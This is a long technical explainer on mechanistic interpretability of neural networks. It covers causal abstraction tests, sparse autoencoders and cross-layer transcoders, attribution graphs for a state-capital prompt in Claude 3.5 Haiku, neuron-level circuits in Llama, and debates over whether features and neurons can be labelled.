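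Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that the test for illusions would also reject good directions. They apply the test to h3 in the three-neuron network. The h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Swapping along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 keeps only 20 percent of its effect even though it clearly carries the input.

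That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Researchers normally give a direction a length of 1 before swapping along it, as Makelov and colleagues do. If we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the neurons become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5 after all. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the loss larger, but by this arithmetic it makes the loss smaller.) But the illusory direction now passes the test as well, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. A network with a single output number has only one direction that affects the output, so this example can't show whether the test works in a larger network.

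Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, in a model that gets over 90 percent right. They count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference, because several components usually carry the same signal and one alone rarely flips an answer. Three components with an effect of this size would together flip an answer.

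Makelov and colleagues concede that in the three-neuron network the difference between a real direction and an illusory one is artificial, because rotating the coordinates can exchange their roles. They argue that this doesn't carry over to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream. For understanding what the model does on ordinary text, comparing a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole layer seems more informative than debating the word "illusory". If swapping the whole layer doesn't change the output in the expected way, the effect of a swap along one direction inside it is poor evidence that the layer normally supplies the variable.

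### How any network can match any algorithm

All these searches use rotations, so they assume that a variable lies in a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible map between activations and new coordinates. They proved that, under certain conditions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it.

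The proof numbers all possible inputs and uses a map that recodes each input's activations as two copies of its number. For example, if inputs 17 and 42 produce different patterns of activations, the map recodes these patterns as (17, 17) and (42, 42). The first coordinate is reserved for the algorithm's variable. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first one determines the variable's value, whatever the variable is. Without a swap, the map turns each code back into the original activations and the network runs as usual.

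If we copy the first coordinate from run 42 into run 17, we get (42, 17), a code that no input produces. The map has to turn this code into some pattern of activations, and since nothing else uses the code, we can choose an unused pattern that makes the network output whatever the algorithm gives after the same swap. Doing this for every possible mixture gives a perfect score. The map is then a lookup table containing the right answer for every swap, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to produce each answer.

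The proof needs five conditions:

- The inputs are countable, as texts are, which guarantees that unused patterns remain.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a place in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so that it agrees with the algorithm when nobody makes a swap.

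Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models, though they note that the second and third can fail. They prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training can find it, so the paper also trained non-linear maps, which were themselves neural networks that can run in reverse. One experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and looked for a variable that records the order of the names in the indirect object task. The maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. They reached over 80 percent in small random networks that had to compare pairs of vectors. These networks don't meet the fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in networks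 the theorem doesn't cover.

Rotations gave more sensible results. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the rotation's score rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. The most complex non-linear map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, even before the model had started to learn the task.

The clearest comparison comes from small networks whose algorithm was known. Let A, B and C be three statements that are each true or false. These two formulas always give the same answer:

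(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

But their intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute the first formula with the values of "A and B" and "B and C" in the second layer. With rotations at that layer, the first formula scored almost perfectly and the second only about 0.75. When they trained networks on the second formula instead, the second scored perfectly and the first about 0.65. Non-linear maps removed nearly all of the difference in both cases, so a researcher using them couldn't have told which algorithm a network had learned.

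Even with these maps, the score stayed near 50 percent for one algorithm, which stores the first of the vectors. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, which suggests that it was too small to hold the lookup table that the proof describes.

### Several algorithms for one network

Allowing only rotations doesn't guarantee a single answer either. The two-neuron network from the start of this section matches the algorithm that computes S = a + b and outputs S + 2c, but it also matches one that computes P = a + b + c and Q = a + b − c and outputs 1.5P − 0.5Q. Under the second algorithm, copying h1 alone from the source run should give 9.5, and it does. Both algorithms correctly predict the result of every swap of their own variables. But individual neurons have good labels under the second algorithm and no separate meaning under the first, where the directions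 have meaning instead.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the results, several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different subspaces within it. Starting from circuits doesn't avoid the problem, because several circuits can account for the same behaviour and several algorithms can fit the same circuit.

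We might prefer the algorithm with S because it is simpler to state, or because S is useful elsewhere in a larger network, but neither reason comes from the interventions. Requiring proportionality wouldn't decide between the two algorithms either, since neither includes detail that makes no difference to the output.

### What to hold fixed

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to keep the restriction to rotations. This brings back an assumption about directions, that the variable lies in a flat subspace, and so commits the researcher to a view of how the network represents information. The assumption is weaker than saying that every direction has a meaning, since Alpaca's two checks each took up hundreds of dimensions with no labels of their own. It also allows for the circles in the modular addition networks, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. It would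 not cover a property that a network encodes in the length of a vector, whatever the vector's direction.

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. They find it natural to trust the rotation in Pythia more than the complex map, because the rotation's score follows the model's ability, but they say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The rotation's score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may learn part of the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones also doesn't prevent the kind of mistake that Makelov and colleagues found, since their direction in the MLP layer was linear.

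Another reply is to test the match on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, the non-linear map no longer found any match in the random Pythia model, as it would if it were only a lookup table for the training names. In the trained model, the map still matched perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. Every match in the random LLaMA also disappeared when the prompts changed.

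The new inputs have to differ from the training data in the right way, though. For the small networks with two equivalent formulas, the non-linear maps matched both formulas even on inputs that weren't in the training data but were drawn at random in the same way. So testing on new inputs can expose a match that has nothing to do with the network's abilities, but it may not show which of several possible algorithms a capable network is using.

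Researchers can also accept that the evidence supports more than one explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an experiment identifies a class of explanations that fit its results equally well, and that researchers should state which interventions and assumptions define the class. They compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at them or weighing them, but anyone can with a magnet. Similarly, if the sentiment of a text changes only when its topic does, no analysis of those texts can separate the model's representations of sentiment and topic.

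They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their main example. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, a researcher can conclude only that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. The result doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new attempts to get around it. A similar claim about Alpaca would be that, on prompts about price ranges, swapping the activations in a certain subspace at one token changes the answer as if the lower-bound check had come out differently. This is narrower than "Alpaca checks the lower bound", and it would still be true if someone found a second algorithm that fits.

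Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter to the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. Then they check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its original than to those of the other model. If they are equally similar to both on average, the score is 1 and the models count as equivalent. If they are always more similar to those of the original, the score is 0.

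Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, two counted its contents, and each had 100 versions. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects broad similarities. On the indirect object task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

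This method doesn't require labels for the variables, but its similarity measure again relies on the assumption about directions, because it depends on how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's. Two models that ran the same algorithm but encoded its variables very differently could therefore look different. The method also relies on earlier work to identify which components matter. A high score between Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B means only that an explanation of the smaller model should hold for the larger one, so someone still has to interpret one of them to determine what its variables are.

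## The capital of the state containing Dallas: learned features and neurons compared

Wu and colleagues could name the variables in Alpaca's price comparison before they searched for them. But for most of what a language model does, nobody has a list of candidate algorithms to test. Researchers can instead break the activations into interpretable units, label those units, and trace which ones produced an answer. Two groups have done this for nearly the same question about a state capital, one with learned features and the other with neurons.

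### From sparse autoencoder to replacement model

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of a model's activations and tries to output the same vector, using only a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as follows:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

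x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f contains one activation for each learned feature, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that sets many of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that use many features. In the simplest version, S(f) is the sum of the activations. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

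The triangle of features A, B and C from the discussion of superposition shows why the penalty is there. The three arrows add up to zero, so A and B each at strength 1 give the same vector as A and B each at strength 2 plus C at strength 1. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the activations add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place, but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder has the same two halves and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.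 If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, then:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The loss again combines reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers.

Letting each feature write to many layers makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it can hide interactions between features. In the longer one, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then kept strengthening each other. If the original model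 does this too, the shorter explanation misdescribes it.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's features in place of all the MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer test model. It chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

A local replacement model is used to study a single prompt. It adds the transcoder's errors back in at every layer and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the added errors guarantee the match.

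With those values fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two features. The effects on a target add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.4 from an error term. Its total input is 3.6, and the ninth that comes from the error term is unexplained. An attribution graph shows all these effects, with features, prompt tokens, errors and possible outputs as its nodes.

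Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues' standard pruning removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Since hundreds of nodes often remain, the researchers group related features by hand and label the groups.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first and then the capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

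Researchers labelled each feature by reading passages that activated it, and then grouped the features. In the resulting graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features, so the model seems to use both routes.

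A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

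For the most specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though for some that were not US states, the new features had to be activated more strongly.

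The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate variable, the state, because the researchers left the Dallas features in place and changed much less than a whole layer.

Carrying out the swap requires only two lists of features, one to switch off and one to switch on. Lindsey and colleagues used labels to draw up the lists and to predict the answer. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. But the explanation needs a label only for each group, so they didn't have to say how one Texas feature differs from another.

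### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt was one of these, but even for it they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of the rest is in the error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, even with an average of 235 features active at each token. Errors matter more in a graph than this number suggests, because any causal chain that reaches an error node stops there. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative of their 18-layer model, only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. In the graph for a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so it did not show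 how the model recognised the request and refused it.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues tested a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ended with the word "Aunt". The graph correctly attributed the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omitted the interesting part, that attention heads attend to whatever followed "Aunt" before. Older methods could explain this. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and left out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

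By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, even when an explanation depends on them. In Claude, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes something up, we need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive.

Labels can also be wrong or too coarse. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They noticed the mistake because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers, but no equivalent check exists for a topic like refusal. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so what looks like a "say during" feature must stand for something narrower.

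The local replacement model predicts the effects of interventions fairly well in nearby layers and badly in distant ones. One layer after a change, its response and the original model's had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. In terms of the three grades of completeness, the Dallas graph predicts the effects of a few large interventions on groups of features, but it is far from providing a bound on the model's behaviour.

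### The same question with neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether this kind of tracing requires learned features. They first tested a simple grammatical task on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent".

They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, m, when they replaced everything outside a circuit C with its average value. They also did the opposite, replacing only the circuit. Scores run from the value with everything replaced, m(none), to the value for the full model:

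Faithfulness = (m(C alone) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Completeness = (m(everything except C) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing the circuit should leave none of the behavior it explains.

To choose the neurons, they estimated each one's contribution by multiplying its gradient (how much m changes per small change in the neuron's activation) by the difference between its activations on the singular and the plural sentence. The estimate can be poor because the gradient predicts the change in m accurately only for small changes in activation. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues got better results from a method called RelP, which treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors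 and part of each activation function as constants when computing the gradient.

RelP also corrects for double counting in multiplication. If two quantities, 3 and 4, multiply to give 12, then activation times gradient credits each of them with 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication, so each gets 6 and the credits add up to the output.

With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, where the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. On the same task and model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy. Tests on two Gemma models supported this result.

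Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the MLP layer's output, which has already been mixed into the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

This doesn't settle how neurons compare with cross-layer transcoders, which Arora and colleagues didn't include in these tests. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, and they scored how easy the units were to interpret. Arora and colleagues point out that the obvious comparison, the same tracing method with neurons in place of features, is missing. Both results could well be right, since a small set of neurons can control a behaviour and still be hard to interpret.

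Arora and colleagues next tested 50 questions about state capitals in the same style. For the Dallas question, they used tracing to select 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the most likely answers. Using neuron descriptions that another project had already generated automatically, they picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

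These groups match the ones in the study of Claude. The match is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers knew those groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and the explanation leaves out the other 234. The labels also fit individual neurons only loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un".

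The interventions are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant, and for every group except "state" this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. Suppressing Texas is a weaker test than the California swap in Claude, though, because we can predict only that the answer will change to another capital, not which one.

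### One variable, two sets of units

The two Dallas studies used different models, so they don't show that one network has two equally good descriptions. The grammatical task comes closer to showing this, because neurons and learned features gave similarly small and accurate circuits in the same model. The two-neuron network that fitted two algorithms was a simple example of a network with two equally good descriptions.

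Each study found a group of units that carries the state, and changing that group changed the model's answer accordingly. Either group can be used to test whether the model works out the state before the capital. This explanation needs the label "Texas", but the label applies to whichever group of units carries that information, and the choice of units is largely a matter of convenience.

Neurons are part of the model, so using them leaves no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. On the grammatical task, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. Learned features are usually easier to interpret, though this helps less if a different training run would have produced different features.

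### How different dictionaries divide the same activations

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They tested for such a set in GPT-2 small with dictionaries of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features.

One test of completeness added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there. Others improved it, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close match in the dictionary of 768.

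Larger dictionaries can also combine properties that the model handles separately, rather than just adding detail. Suppose a model represents colour and shape in perpendicular directions, with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A larger dictionary could have a feature for each of the nine combinations. A blue square then activates one feature, whose direction lies between blue and square, at a strength of √2, or about 1.4. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the nine combinations, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

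Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. It used an average of four parts per feature, which accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. Many features therefore divide into readable parts, but the parts don't fully account for them.

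Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 percent of their features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 33,000 features, they shared 42 percent. Features that appeared in several runs were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good labels, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that the feature would appear in another run.

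Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. The smaller dictionary may explain some of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

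The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. Suppose, for example, that a model stores the time of day as a position on a circle. One run's dictionary might have features for about one, three and five o'clock, and another's for about two, four and six, but the plane that contains the circle would be the same in every run. Each feature would have an accurate label, yet neither dictionary would have found the model's real units, because the model uses the whole circle.

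The shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By one measure, it has about 60 percent as many dimensions as the full space, compared with 80 percent for the stable features. Knowing that two runs agree on this region is therefore much less informative than knowing they agree on a circle.

Learned features can also break up a structure that the model uses, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in models that add numbers. In a joint report on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other groups observed that transcoders don't recover this structure. Transcoders produce something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. These features may predict the right sums but miss the pattern that relates one sum to the next.

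### Random baselines and practical tests

If labels are easy to find even for features that a model doesn't use, then finding a label is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels fitted the resulting features about as well as they did features from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still carries information about which words are in the text, so a feature can respond to a word without any learned computation.

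Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the sparse autoencoder partly random. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder tested explained 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43 percent. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong.

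For real activations, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted some of the weights to random values or close to them:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
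| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure is an intervention. For example, the researchers tried to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still said that Parisians speak French.

The strongest of these baselines is only partly random. Its feature directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, so training could determine up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length, and the encoder could learn when each feature should fire. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the intervention score to about 0.6. Training clearly adds something, but these tests are poor at detecting it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They didn't test transcoders, so the results may not apply to the Dallas graph.

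They also cite disappointing results from practical applications, including those published in 2025 by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Arora and colleagues likewise note that methods trained to find a particular concept often do better than sparse autoencoders. If we have examples of a concept, we can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the activations without a dictionary.

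Supporters mostly defend sparse autoencoders as a way to find things nobody thought to look for. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath see probes as tools for testing hypotheses, and sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as tools for generating hypotheses that researchers must then check by other means. Leask and colleagues think sparse autoencoders may remain useful even without a canonical set of features, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

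This defence seems right for the Dallas example, because the California swap would support the claim about an intermediate state even if another training run had divided the Texas features differently. But accepting the defence means giving up the stronger claim that the labelled features are the model's own parts, and a complete explanation built from those features would need that claim.

### When the labels are right and the weights mislead

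An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about capitals in general. A natural way to get a general account would be to label every feature once and then read off the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

Superposition makes weights hard to interpret. In the triangle, a unit that writes along arrow A has a weight of −0.5 to any unit that reads along arrow B, whether or not A has anything to do with B. Researchers call such a weight an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. An effect in a graph is the weight times the source's activation, so features that are off on a prompt contribute nothing.

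Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and it represents a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens in a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. It can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so we know what they mean, but someone who read the weight would still wrongly conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions".

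Turner and colleagues scored weights for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over ordinary text. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. The small effect it does have raises the loss.

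Large weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic script. A third feature, which fires on line breaks in computer code, responds to code earlier in the text, and negative weights from spaces and similar tokens keep it from firing in the wrong place. It seemed to depend mostly on a token's position in the text, but position affects it by two routes that almost cancel.

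Turner and colleagues needed about 331 million weights to describe the whole model in terms of tokens, positions and features. They could remove the least effective 70 percent and raise the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. That still leaves nearly 100 million weights, over thirty times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only the helpful weights would also leave too many, because nearly half of the weights they sampled helped at least slightly on average.

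They conclude that reading a model's general circuits requires identifying interference, but that this is not enough. They think the choice of units is the greater obstacle, because describing the same model can take many weights in one set of units and few in another. For example, units that grouped tokens by language or part of speech might replace thousands of separate weights with a simple rule, such as "a token that ends a word leads to a token that begins a new word."

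## Labelling the neurons of image and language models

Researchers turned to learned features because most neurons seemed impossible to label. In late 2026, some of them argued that most neurons in modern models do have short, accurate labels. If they are right, researchers don't need to train a dictionary first, or worry that the next training run will divide the Texas features differently. The dispute starts with InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that provided the best-known evidence against labelling neurons.

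### Cats, cars and dogs

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that detected cars, but whose signal seemed to spread in the next layer over a set of neurons that detected dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and called this superposition.

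Whether a car signal in dog neurons counts as superposition depends on whether later neurons use it. For example, a dog might raise one of four dog neurons to 3, while a car raises all four to 1. A later neuron that adds up the four and fires above 3.5 would detect cars, because a dog gives a total of 3 and a car a total of 4. If no later neuron uses the car signal in a similar way, the signal is only a side effect.

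In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads that combination. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and thinks that he and Olah mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition. He knows of no second published circuit with the right shape. He thinks the other neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

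Anyone can test the claim about the V shape by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car. It is harder to be sure that nothing uses the car signal, because several later neurons could each use part of it without looking like car detectors.

Researchers found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made them look even worse. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and the training data the same. After retraining, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

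Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests the two explanations against each other. If superposition explains mixed neurons, a smaller network should put more unrelated things into each neuron. In the small networks, neurons instead covered broader categories. For example, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds.

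This is good evidence that an image classifier can work with neurons that people can label. We learn less from it about the original InceptionV1, which classified images without such neurons in its last layer. A causal explanation of that network's answers would have to use other units in that layer, or describe its neurons in a more complicated way. Whether people can label a network's neurons therefore depends partly on how engineers built it.

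### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The intermediate step connects the pair of letters with the phrase about home repairs, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might miss the connection and call the neuron polysemantic. The mixture is therefore very different from the arbitrary binary codes discussed earlier, where a neuron fires for four memorised facts that have nothing in common. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find. They too came to respond to things close to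 what they already responded to.

An obvious weakness of this idea is that people can connect almost any two things if they choose the steps afterwards. For example, a neuron that fires on France and hotels might have grown from France to Paris, then to Paris Hilton, and then to hotels, or it might be an arbitrary mixture that someone has made up a story to explain. Checkpoints saved during training can distinguish the two, because if the story is true, the neuron responded to Paris before it responded to hotels. Cammarata says that the pattern holds everywhere he has watched neurons grow, but his 90 percent estimate for language models comes from looking at finished models.

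This kind of history explains why one neuron responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", but it isn't necessarily part of an explanation of what the finished network does. To explain why the network predicts a particular next word in a sentence about shelves, we need to know what the neuron adds and which later parts of the network use it. Both could be the same even if the neuron had acquired its triggers in a different order.

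### The scores of 2023

At first, the neurons of language models looked even harder to label than those of InceptionV1. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The same year, Cammarata and others at OpenAI tried to automate the labelling. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and described what they had in common. It then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. They scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. By the most generous measure, they found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

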